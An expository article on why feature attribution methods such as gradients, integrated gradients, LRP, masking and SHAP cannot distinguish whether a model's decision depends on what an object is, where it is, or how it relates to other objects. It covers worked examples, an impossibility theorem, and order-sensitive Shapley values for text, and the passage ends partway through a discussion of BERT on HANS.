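# Why feature attribution struggles to explain where things are rather than what they are

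## What feature attribution measures, and three things a decision can depend on

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine learning model by scoring how much each part of the input (a pixel, a word, an object) contributed to it. Researchers usually show the scores as colours over the image or text, and call the result a heatmap or saliency map. People who check models for hidden flaws rely on these maps. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from two hospitals, one of them a cancer centre that prints a timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. The detector could learn to rely on the timestamp, and a heatmap that highlighted that corner would reveal that it had.

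Answers about space are harder to explain with a heatmap. Suppose someone gives a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, a photograph of a breakfast table and asks which side of the plate the cup is on. The model answers "left", and the heatmap highlights only the cup and the plate. Quite different models could produce this map. One compares the horizontal positions of the two objects. Another checks that there is a plate somewhere, then answers according to which half of the photograph the cup is in. A third has learned from its training captions that "left" is the more common word when cups and plates appear together, and would still answer "left" if someone swapped them. Each model needs both objects, so each can give both a high score, and the map doesn't show why the answer was "left".

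### What gets a score

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, represents a model as a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into one number, and an attribution as a list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature. Someone has to choose the number. For an image classifier, it is usually the score of one class. For the breakfast question, it could be the score of "left" as the next word. For a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from reward to choose actions, it could be the score that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing) gives to one action, and the input is often a frame of a game.

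Most current language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens. A token is a piece of a word or, in models that take images, a small patch of the picture. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a further signal, the position encoding, indicates the token's place in the sequence. An attribution method typically scores the numbers in the embedding and adds them up to get one score per token. Transformers also compute attention weights, which control how much one token's representation depends on another's, and people often display these weights as heatmaps. Sarpong and Commey recount evidence that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so attention alone is a poor measure of contribution.

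### The main families of methods

The oldest family for deep networks uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives:

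$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A high score marks a pixel that needs little change to move the output a lot. A close relative multiplies the gradient by the input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero.

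Both scores fail where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and so are both scores, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

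Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures contributions against a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image or, for text, an embedding of zeros:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how much each feature changes the output along that line. In the example, the input goes from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is correct. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral.

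Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes backwards through the network one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin by giving the output unit a "relevance" equal to the output itself. Each unit $k$ then hands its relevance $R_k$ down to the units that feed it:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k$$

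Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$. Each unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, and the relevances in each layer add up to the same total. Many redistribution rules would keep that total constant, and Bach and colleagues acknowledge that this alone does not guarantee a meaningful map. Shrikumar and colleagues show that in networks with piecewise linear units, the rule above gives the same scores as gradient times input, provided that the denominator includes the bias terms.

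Masking needs no gradients. It hides part of the input and watches the output:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with part } p \text{ replaced by a neutral value})$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A part of the image scores high if covering it lowers that probability. Much of the field is a variation on this idea. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one scheme, in which they differ only in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise the effects.

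Hiding one part at a time ignores the possibility that a part matters only in company. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over all the company a feature could have:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Feature $i$'s score is the average change in the output when that feature is restored, taken over all orders in which the features can be restored one by one. The sum covers so many subsets that exact computation becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software estimates it from samples. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known version. They also proved that, for a given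 definition of a missing feature, Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy three modest conditions: the scores account for the whole output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model raises that feature's contribution or leaves it unchanged.

### Completeness

The condition that scores account for the whole output has a general form, which most of the literature calls completeness:

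$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness means that the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output. Integrated gradients satisfy it for any baseline, and so do Shapley values if "missing" means "set to the baseline". LRP instead distributes $f(x)$ itself. Raw gradients do not sum to any particular quantity, and gradient times input satisfies completeness in general only for linear models. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to a score's magnitude and sign. A score of 0.3 is then a share of a known amount, whereas scores without completeness support little more than a ranking.

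How the total is divided among the features depends on the method and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature ½. Masking either feature alone takes the output from 1 to 0, so masking gives each feature 1, and the scores add up to twice the actual change in output. With the baseline $(1,0)$, integrated gradients give 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, though the model and prediction are the same. Two complete methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

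That function is about the simplest comparison there is, and an answer of "left" also depends on a comparison. Completeness guarantees that the attributions to the cup, the plate and everything else add up to the right total. It doesn't show which property of the cup accounts for the cup's attribution.

### Identity, position and relation

An output has an identity cause when it depends on what a thing is, or on whether it is present. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a dog with a ball, the classifier answers "pomeranian" for most positions of the grey square, but "tennis ball" when the square hides the dog's face and leaves the ball visible. Identity causes are also common in text. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, apparently because of something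 in the training data. In a game, an agent acts on an identity cause if it fires whenever an enemy is on the screen, no matter where the enemy is.

Some models' decisions can depend only on what is in the input, not where it is. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to a neural network that reads words in sequence and to a classifier that uses a bag of words, which counts the words in a document and discards their order. LRP gives both models one relevance score per input variable. The scores alone don't show that word order can affect the neural network's decisions but not the bag-of-words classifier's.

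A cause is positional when the output depends on where something is in the image, the sequence or the world. Zhou and colleagues describe a dataset in which every image has a watermark, on the top edge if the label is positive and on the bottom edge if it is negative. The mark is the same in both cases, so only its position carries information. They add that a model could answer "negative" because the top edge is empty, in which case that empty strip should get the high score. In text, the hand-written rule that a question opening with "when" asks for a date is partly positional, since "when" is a much weaker clue in the middle of a sentence. A game agent also relies on position if it jumps whenever it reaches a certain column of the screen, whether or not there is a pit.

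The answer to the breakfast question is a relational cause, which means the output depends on a relation between two or more things, such as "left of", "nearer than" or "before". Readers of "the dog chased the cat" can tell which animal did the chasing from the order of the nouns around the verb. An agent that moves its paddle up whenever the ball is above the paddle is responding to the ball's position relative to the paddle, and would do the same anywhere on the screen.

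We can tell these causes apart with an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable with the rest held fixed. If we replace the cup with a bowl in the same place, any change in the answer comes from identity. If we slide the cup and the plate together across the table without changing their arrangement, any change comes from position. Moving the cup alone would change both its place in the photograph and its relation to the plate. Attribution methods use a different experiment or none at all. Sarpong and Commey warn that most of them, including all gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

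Features can also work jointly without any relation in the present sense. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on DNA sequences 200 letters long. A sequence counted as positive if it contained both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, and as negative if it contained only one of them. Under that rule the patterns may come in either order and at any distance, so the cause is the presence of two things, and their arrangement is irrelevant. (Gradient times input missed GATA altogether. DeepLIFT, the authors' own method, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, found both.)

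Attribution can credit a relation when the relation is an input. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a chemistry network that receives features for single atoms and for pairs of atoms, such as the type of bond between them or their distance along the molecule. On one molecule, pairs with a bond accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. The scores can be read as percentages because they are complete, and they concern relations because someone encoded the relations by hand. A photograph of a breakfast table has no input for "left of". Sundararajan and colleagues say their work does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

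### Two meanings of "where"

Vision researchers have long made a complaint about heatmaps that sounds like the opposite of the one here. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, write that attribution helps people find "where" in an image to look but not "what" in that region drives the decision. If a heatmap highlights an animal's ears, the reader still doesn't know whether their pointedness or their width drove the decision.

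Colin and colleagues had 1,150 participants study a classifier's decisions and then predict its answers on new images without heatmaps. While studying the decisions, most participants saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods. On photographs of huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background, three of the six methods clearly improved the predictions. Three also helped with a hard task on leaves. No method helped on photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier got wrong. The fox images were also the ones where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike, which fits the idea that people couldn't tell what the classifier was using in those regions. This is a correlation over only three datasets, but the study also tested whether unfaithful or overly complex heatmaps explained the failure, and neither did. *Sparks of Explainability*,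 Fel's 2024 doctoral thesis, takes the same view of attribution and turns to methods that extract the visual concepts a model uses.

In this complaint, "where" means the location of the evidence, which heatmaps show to some extent. Simonyan and colleagues used heatmaps to draw boxes around objects in a localisation contest. Their network had not been given object locations in training, and they reached an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, which was trained with locations, reached 29.9%. In a less encouraging test, Zhou and colleagues planted artefacts in bird photographs and scrambled the labels so that a classifier had to rely on the artefacts to be accurate. None of the five methods they tried consistently assigned its scores to the artefacts. SHAP did best, assigning an average of 69% of the total score to the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image.

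"Where" can also mean location as a cause. An attribution map can show exactly where the evidence is without showing whether its location affected the decision. Zeiler and Fergus used their grey square to show that the evidence for "pomeranian" is at the dog's face, wherever the face is in the frame. In a separate test, they shifted five sample images up and down and found that the network's output was stable. The bright spot on the map therefore marks a location that had little effect on the output. For Zhou and colleagues' watermarks, location would completely determine the output, yet the map would again show a bright spot.

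Both complaints can apply to the same map. On the breakfast table, the bright patch over the cup doesn't show whether the model recognised the cup by its handle, rim or colour, which is the gap that Colin and Fel point to. It also doesn't show whether the answer depended on the cup's presence, its place in the photograph or its side of the plate. A concept method that labelled the patch "handle" would partly close the first gap but not the second, because the cup has the same handle on either side of the plate.

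## Why a score on a pixel or word cannot separate a thing from its place

A row of four cells is enough to reproduce the problem of the breakfast table, and it is small enough to work out by hand. Object A is in cell 1, object B is in cell 3, and the other two cells are empty. Three models take the row as input and output 1 or 0:

- The presence model outputs 1 if A and B are both in the row, in any cells.
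- The order model outputs 1 if A is to the left of B.
- The place model outputs 1 if A is in cell 1 and B is in cell 3.

All three models output 1 for this row, but for different reasons. The presence model responds to which items are in the row (an identity cause), the order model to the order of the items (a relational cause), and the place model to where an item is (a positional cause).

Masking replaces an object with an empty cell. If it hides A, B or both, every model outputs 0, because each of them needs both objects. The masking score is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 for A and 1 for B, in all three models. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the objects can return to an empty row:

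$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Restoring A changes nothing if A is restored first, and raises the output from 0 to 1 if B is already there, so A gets the average, ½. B gets ½ by the same calculation. The empty cells get 0, since masking an empty cell doesn't change it. So the three models have identical heatmaps.

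Two moves tell them apart. We can swap A and B, or shift both objects one cell to the right:

| Row | Presence model | Order model | Place model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, empty, B, empty (original) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One or both objects hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, empty, A, empty (swapped) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, A, empty, B (shifted) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are 12 ways to put A and B into separate cells, and masking tests only one of them. A model that needs both objects could output either 0 or 1 for each of the other 11 arrangements, so $2^{11}$ = 2,048 different models have the same scores. More computation wouldn't distinguish them, because the scores are already exact.

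### Hiding and fading

Masking an object removes its identity, its place and its relations to everything else at the same time, so a drop in the output could come from the loss of any of them. Lundberg and Lee define an additive explanation as a linear function of binary variables, one per feature, with 1 for present and 0 for missing. Neither value can represent a feature that is present but somewhere else. Their definition also covers LIME, an earlier method that switches off random patches of an image and fits a linear model to the outputs. On the row, LIME would fit the same four outputs for all three models.

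Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to highlighting in general in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*. Their system uses LIME to pick the most important patches, then swaps patches in pairs instead of hiding them. Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples, looks for a rule that separates the swaps that preserve the classifier's answer from those that change it. They tested the system on a small network trained to detect a green square to the left of a blue one. For one image, the original and its swapped versions gave three positive and four negative examples. Aleph found the correct rule, which fitted all seven.

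This shows that swapping can recover a relation that masking misses. However, Rabold and colleagues let Aleph build its rules only from colours and relations such as "left of", so its rules could not have shown that a classifier relied on absolute position. The swap alone also doesn't separate the order model from the place model on the four-cell row.

Integrated gradients follow a path from a baseline to the input, so they need models with intermediate values. Let $a_i$ be the strength of A in cell $i$ and $b_j$ the strength of B in cell $j$, each between 0 and 1. Smooth versions of the three models are:

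$$f_{\text{presence}} = \Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j b_j\Big), \qquad f_{\text{order}} = \sum_{i<j} a_i b_j, \qquad f_{\text{place}} = a_1 b_3$$

On the straight line from a blank row to the actual one, $a_1$ and $b_3$ rise together from 0 to 1 and everything else stays at 0. All three formulas reduce to $a_1 b_3$, so each object gets ½ in every model. The path fades A into cell 1 and B into cell 3, but never puts A in cell 2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a wider class of methods that allows bent paths, as long as each input goes steadily from its baseline value to its final one. These paths have the same limitation, because a cell that is empty at both ends stays empty throughout.

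The baseline can be the swapped row instead of a blank one. Completeness then means that the scores add up to 0 for the presence model and 1 for the other two, so the totals now differ. But each total is the output on the original row minus the output on the swapped row, so running the model twice gives the same number without computing any attributions.

### The effect of a small shift

The plain gradient does contain information about other places. In the smooth presence model, the derivative with respect to $a_4$ is 1, so strengthening A in cell 4 would raise the output. In the order model, this derivative is 0 because an A in cell 4 has no B to its right. Subtracting the derivative with respect to $a_1$ from each gives the effect of moving A from cell 1 to cell 4, which is 0 for the presence model and −1 for the order model.

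The usual heatmaps lose this information. Gradient times input multiplies the derivatives in the empty cells by zero. If we keep the plain gradient but colour each cell by its larger derivative, the maps for the presence and order models both show four equal cells.

The same calculation works for a photograph. A pixel gradient measures how the output responds when one pixel gets slightly brighter. To find out how it responds when the contents move, treat the image as a function $\xi(p)$, the brightness at point $p$, and move everything by a small displacement $u$. The pixel at $p$ now shows what used to be at $p - u$:

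$$\xi(p-u) \approx \xi(p) - \nabla \xi(p) \cdot u$$

Here $\nabla \xi(p)$ is the image slope, which gives the direction and rate at which brightness increases across the picture. Multiplying each pixel's change in brightness by the network's gradient at that pixel, and adding up, gives the change in the output:

$$\Delta f \approx -\sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\,\big(\nabla \xi(p)\cdot u\big)$$

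*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) derives this expression for deformations in general. Its version has the opposite sign because its displacement points from each pixel to the place its new content comes from. A shift is the special case in which $u$ is the same everywhere.

Only edges contribute to the sum, since the slope is zero where brightness is uniform. Take one line of pixels across a bright bar on a black background. Brightness rises with slope $s$ at the left edge and falls with slope $-s$ at the right edge. Moving the bar a distance $u$ to the right changes the output by

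$$\Delta f \approx s\,u\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{left}})$$

where $g_{\text{left}}$ and $g_{\text{right}}$ are the pixel gradients at the two edges. If both are 0.5, the shift has no effect. If the left one is −0.5 and the right one 0.5, the output changes by $su$. A heatmap of absolute gradients looks the same in both cases. Gradient times input keeps the sign, but it multiplies by brightness where the shift formula multiplies by slope, so it can give high scores to the flat interior of the bar, where a small shift changes nothing. Someone with the image and the signed gradients could easily compute the effect of a shift. Someone with only the finished heatmap could not.

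In trained networks, sensitivity to brightness and sensitivity to displacement are at least partly separate. Alaifari and colleagues deformed images that two ImageNet classifiers had classified correctly, and fooled the classifiers on about 99% of them. The largest displacement in each deformation averaged about 0.6 of a pixel. They also trained two digit classifiers to resist such deformations, but an attack that changes only brightness still succeeded every time. *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients* (Xia and Li, 2020) compares networks trained to have small pixel gradients with networks trained to have small gradients with respect to displacement. In one pair, both networks were about 83% accurate on clean images, but under a deformation attack the network with small pixel gradients was 31% accurate and the other was 63% accurate. The deformation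 attacks push neighbouring pixels in different directions, so they show that displacement matters but not what happens when a whole object moves.

The shift formula can also be applied to one object at a time, by setting $u$ to zero outside it. If the output depends only on the displacement between the cup and the plate, the effects of moving each one alone must add up to zero. If it also depends on where either object is in the image, they usually won't. However, the test only covers small shifts. When the cup is well to the left of the plate, moving either one by a pixel may not change the output, and then both effects are zero whatever the model relies on. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) uses such derivatives, averaged over a dataset, to measure how networks respond to tiny translations and other transformations, and describes them as only a proxy for behaviour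 under large ones.

### Coordinates as features

Some models take positions as inputs, and for others we can list the objects' coordinates ourselves. A position can then have its own score. If a model uses a ball's height and ignores its colour, the height gets the credit.

Relations are harder. Suppose a game-playing model outputs the ball's height minus the paddle's height. Both heights average 50 over the training data, and both are now 70. For a linear model with features treated as independent, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP score as the weight times the feature's distance from its mean:

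$$\phi_{\text{ball}} = +1\times(70-50) = +20, \qquad \phi_{\text{paddle}} = -1\times(70-50) = -20$$

The output is 0 because the ball and paddle are level, yet the scores make it look as if two strong influences happen to cancel. If both were at height 50, they would be just as level, but both scores would be zero. Each score measures how far an object is from its own average height, so the ball's score would still be +20 if the paddle were anywhere else.

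A model that never compares the two heights can produce the same scores. Suppose it adds 20 if the ball is above 50, subtracts 20 if the ball is below 50, and does the reverse for the paddle. If each object spends half its time above 50, the scores at (70, 70) are again +20 and −20, and the output is again 0. With the ball at 60 and the paddle at 90, the model that compares heights outputs −30, but the other still outputs 0.

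### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about what scores can reveal, which covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. If the baseline is a distribution of inputs instead of a single input, completeness uses the model's average output over that distribution. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

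The theorem concerns how a model's output behaves when one feature, $x_j$, varies within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. It makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take values beyond this interval on both sides, and the baseline gives some probability to such values. Second, for any behaviour we want to ask about inside the interval, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way there and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, easily satisfy the second assumption for piecewise linear behaviour.

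Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its score. We can see why from a model that uses only one feature, $f(x) = h(x_j)$. Linearity and completeness leave no choice about the score:

$$\phi_j = h(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(X_j)\big]$$

The average on the right is taken over the baseline. Raising or lowering $h$ far from the input changes this average, and therefore the score, without changing how $h$ behaves near the input. A function that rises at $x_j$ can therefore get the same score as one that falls there.

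Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose an auditor uses the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The test's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the auditor correctly keeps that hypothesis. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the second, that the auditor correctly rejects it. For any complete and linear method,

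$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the model meets this bound exactly, so no test based on these scores can guarantee better results than guessing. SHAP satisfies both conditions and still has this problem, so the result doesn't show that reasonable conditions on attribution contradict each other, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it that way.

The theorem applies to both spatial and non-spatial features. It can concern whether the output would rise if a ball were a little higher, or if a pixel were a little brighter. It does not cover every attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient does show whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The four-cell example is narrower than the theorem, but it also applies to masking scores, which are not complete.

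A worst-case guarantee might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution scores could predict the effect of small changes to single features. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

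*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because a linear summary cannot be expected to capture a function with many linear pieces. But the counterexamples need only two pieces outside the interval. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead of single features, which can help when features act together. It wouldn't help with the four-cell row, because the group of A and B would get a score of 1 in all three models. An interaction score for the pair would also be 1 in all three.

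Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that explanations can be uninformative because the models are too complex. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but becomes informative once the depth is bounded. Gradients likewise become informative if they are bounded and cannot change too fast. These results are for tabular data, and they suggest that knowing a model is simple can make its scores useful. That isn't enough in the case of the row, because even if we knew that the model was one of the three, masking scores would not rule out any of them.

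Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model directly on many changed inputs. To detect whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, they sample $n$ values at random. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

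With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. For ten pixels that may contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. This is a good reason to vary an object's position directly, since a position in an image takes two numbers to specify and the object may cover thousands of pixels.

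### Can better features solve the problem?

A defender of attribution could reply that the scores are correct but the features are wrong, because we are asking about place and order using a list of features that contains neither. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, partly support this reply. They argue that an explanation summarises a function much as a mean summarises a dataset, and that researchers should design each one to answer a specific question. But they also argue that existing attribution methods differ so much in which features they score as important that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

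de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, put the idea into practice. One neural network encodes an image as a short list of properties and another turns such a list back into an image. To treat a property as missing, they replace its value with the value from another image, generate the new picture and run the model on it. Shapley values then go to properties instead of pixels.

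They tested this on images of a single white shape that varies in kind, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The model being explained was a hand-written rule that counted white pixels in the top half of the image. The Shapley values were correctly large for vertical position and size, and small for everything else. For one shape that lay entirely in the bottom half, vertical position was the main reason for the output.

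So the reply is right about position, because this method moves the object. When vertical position is "missing", the generated pictures show the shape at other heights. Researchers have done something similar for text by treating word order as a feature. The results depend on how well the encoding separates the properties. In a test on handwritten digits, de Mijolla and colleagues found that the encoding mixed stroke thickness with the size of the hole in the digit, which can distort the scores.

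Attribution scores can obscure position even when the input consists of coordinates, if each feature groups several coordinates together. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026) studies Shapley values for recordings of human movement, which give the coordinates of each joint over time. Its features can be time windows, joints, or combinations of the two. For example, a walking recording with 4 windows and 17 joints has 68 combinations. Each feature includes all the coordinates of the joints and times it covers, so a high score for the knee doesn't show whether its height or its sideways position mattered.

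To score a relation, someone must also think of it and add it to the list. For the ball and paddle, we could describe the scene by the ball's height and the difference between the two heights (ball minus paddle), which contain the same information as the two separate heights. The model that outputs the difference now gets a score of 0 for both features, as it should, because the ball and paddle are level and are also level on average. But another model might ignore the ball and output the negative of the paddle's height. In the new description, that output equals the difference minus the ball's height. With both objects at 70, SHAP gives the difference a score of 0 and the ball's height a score of −20, even though moving the ball alone would not change the output.

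## Shapley values that treat word order as a feature

In text, a feature's position is easy to state and change because every word in a sentence has a numbered place. Ordinary Shapley values are computed by hiding and restoring words, but always in their original places. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, also let the words move. They treat whether a word is present and whether it is in the right place as separate features, and score each one.

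### Two players for each word

A sentence of $n$ words becomes a game with $2n$ players, because each word has an occurrence feature and an order feature. When a word loses its occurrence feature, a random word or a neutral token replaces it. When it loses its order feature, it stays in the sentence but may move. The scores come from the usual Shapley formula applied to all $2n$ features, where $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are intact. The average is taken over random replacements for the missing words and random shuffles of the words that may move. The scores still add up to the model's output on the original sentence minus its average output when every feature is removed. If no word may move, every order feature scores 0 and the occurrence features get their ordinary Shapley values.

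There are two ways to shuffle. Lu and Datta illustrate them with the sequence a, b, c, d, where a and b have kept their order features and c and d have lost theirs:

- Absolute shuffling leaves a in first place and b in second. Only c and d can trade places, so the possible orders are abcd and abdc.
- Relative shuffling keeps a directly in front of b but lets the pair slide along the sequence. The possible orders are abcd, abdc, cabd, dabc, cdab and dcab.

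Sliding the pair a, b to a new position changes a model's output if the output depends on a and b being in the first two places, but not if it depends only on a coming right before b. Comparing the two kinds of score can therefore help separate a positional cause from a relational one.

Shapley values can be worked out in full for a two-word input, A followed by B. As with the four-cell row, one model outputs 1 if both words are present, and another outputs 1 only if A also comes before B. In the first model, each word gets ½ and each position gets 0. In the second, when both words have been restored but neither position has, a shuffle puts them in the right order half the time, so the average output is ½. Under absolute shuffling, restoring either position raises this to 1, since fixing one of two words also fixes the other. The four players, two words and two positions, can be restored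 in 24 orders. A's position comes after both words and before B's position in only two of them, so its score is $\tfrac{2}{24} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{24}$.

| Model and type of shuffling | Each word | Each position |
|---|---|---|
| Both words present, either type | 1/2 | 0 |
| A before B, absolute | 11/24 | 1/24 |
| A before B, relative | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The positions get credit only in the model that uses order, but the sizes of the scores are easy to misread. Under absolute shuffling, the two positions together get only 1/12 of the credit, although swapping the words would change the output from 1 to 0. The share is small because order matters only when both words are present, and a random shuffle often preserves their order.

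### Three duplicate detectors

Lu and Datta first tested the method on networks that had learned known rules. The inputs were sequences of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 200. The networks were small transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time. They learned to answer one of three questions:

1. Are the first two symbols the same?
2. Are any two neighbouring symbols the same?
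3. Are any two symbols the same, wherever they are?

The first rule depends on fixed places, the second on a relation, and the third only on which symbols are present. The networks were at least 98% accurate on average. Lu and Datta then explained the networks' answers on 1,000 sequences that begin with a duplicate, such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, for which the correct answer to all three questions is yes.

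Ordinary Shapley values gave the same explanation for all three rules, that the first two symbols matter equally and the rest don't matter. The order-sensitive values distinguished the rules. With absolute shuffling, the positions of the first two symbols got credit under the first two rules and none under the third. With relative shuffling, credit under the second rule stayed on those two positions, because the pair still counts after it shifts. Under the first rule, credit spread over all eight positions, because letting any other symbol move almost always shifts the pair away from the start.

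To measure accuracy, Lu and Datta wrote down the ideal explanation for each network, with a 1 for every occurrence or order feature that its rule uses and a 0 for the rest. They then correlated each method's scores with this ideal. For the transformers, the average correlations were:

| Method | All 16 features | The 8 occurrence features |
|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive Shapley, absolute | 0.96 | 0.99 |
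| Order-sensitive Shapley, relative | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary Shapley | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Plain gradients | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline for position | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients, shuffled baseline for position | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values is about as high as any method can get without scoring position, so it doesn't mean they scored the words badly. Lu and Datta filled in the missing position scores with zeros. A method that scored the words perfectly and every position 0 would have a correlation of about 0.65 for each of the first two rules and 1 for the third, which averages to 0.77.

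The gradient methods did worse, even on the words. Lu and Datta obtained position scores from these methods by applying them to the transformer's position embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode each place. They suggest three reasons for the failure. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which isn't the same as removing the order. A fixed baseline for the position embeddings doesn't correspond to any valid sequence, while a baseline that averages over shuffles is slow to converge. And integrated gradients pass through points between one position's embedding and another's, which may not represent any position. The approach can't be used on an LSTM, which has no position embeddings. These results don't cover methods with special rules for position encodings, such as some forms of relevance propagation.

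Extra players increase the computation the method needs. For these short sequences, it took about 2,300 to 2,500 runs of the model per input, compared with 330 for ordinary Shapley values.

### Sentences that share the same words

Lu and Datta then studied BERT, a widely used transformer from 2018, and several of its relatives. One task was natural language inference, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT model trained for this task did well on its usual test set but poorly on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes models relying on shared words. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyers" doesn't imply "The lawyers visited the doctors". On HANS pairs like this one, where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, the model was right less than 20% of the time.

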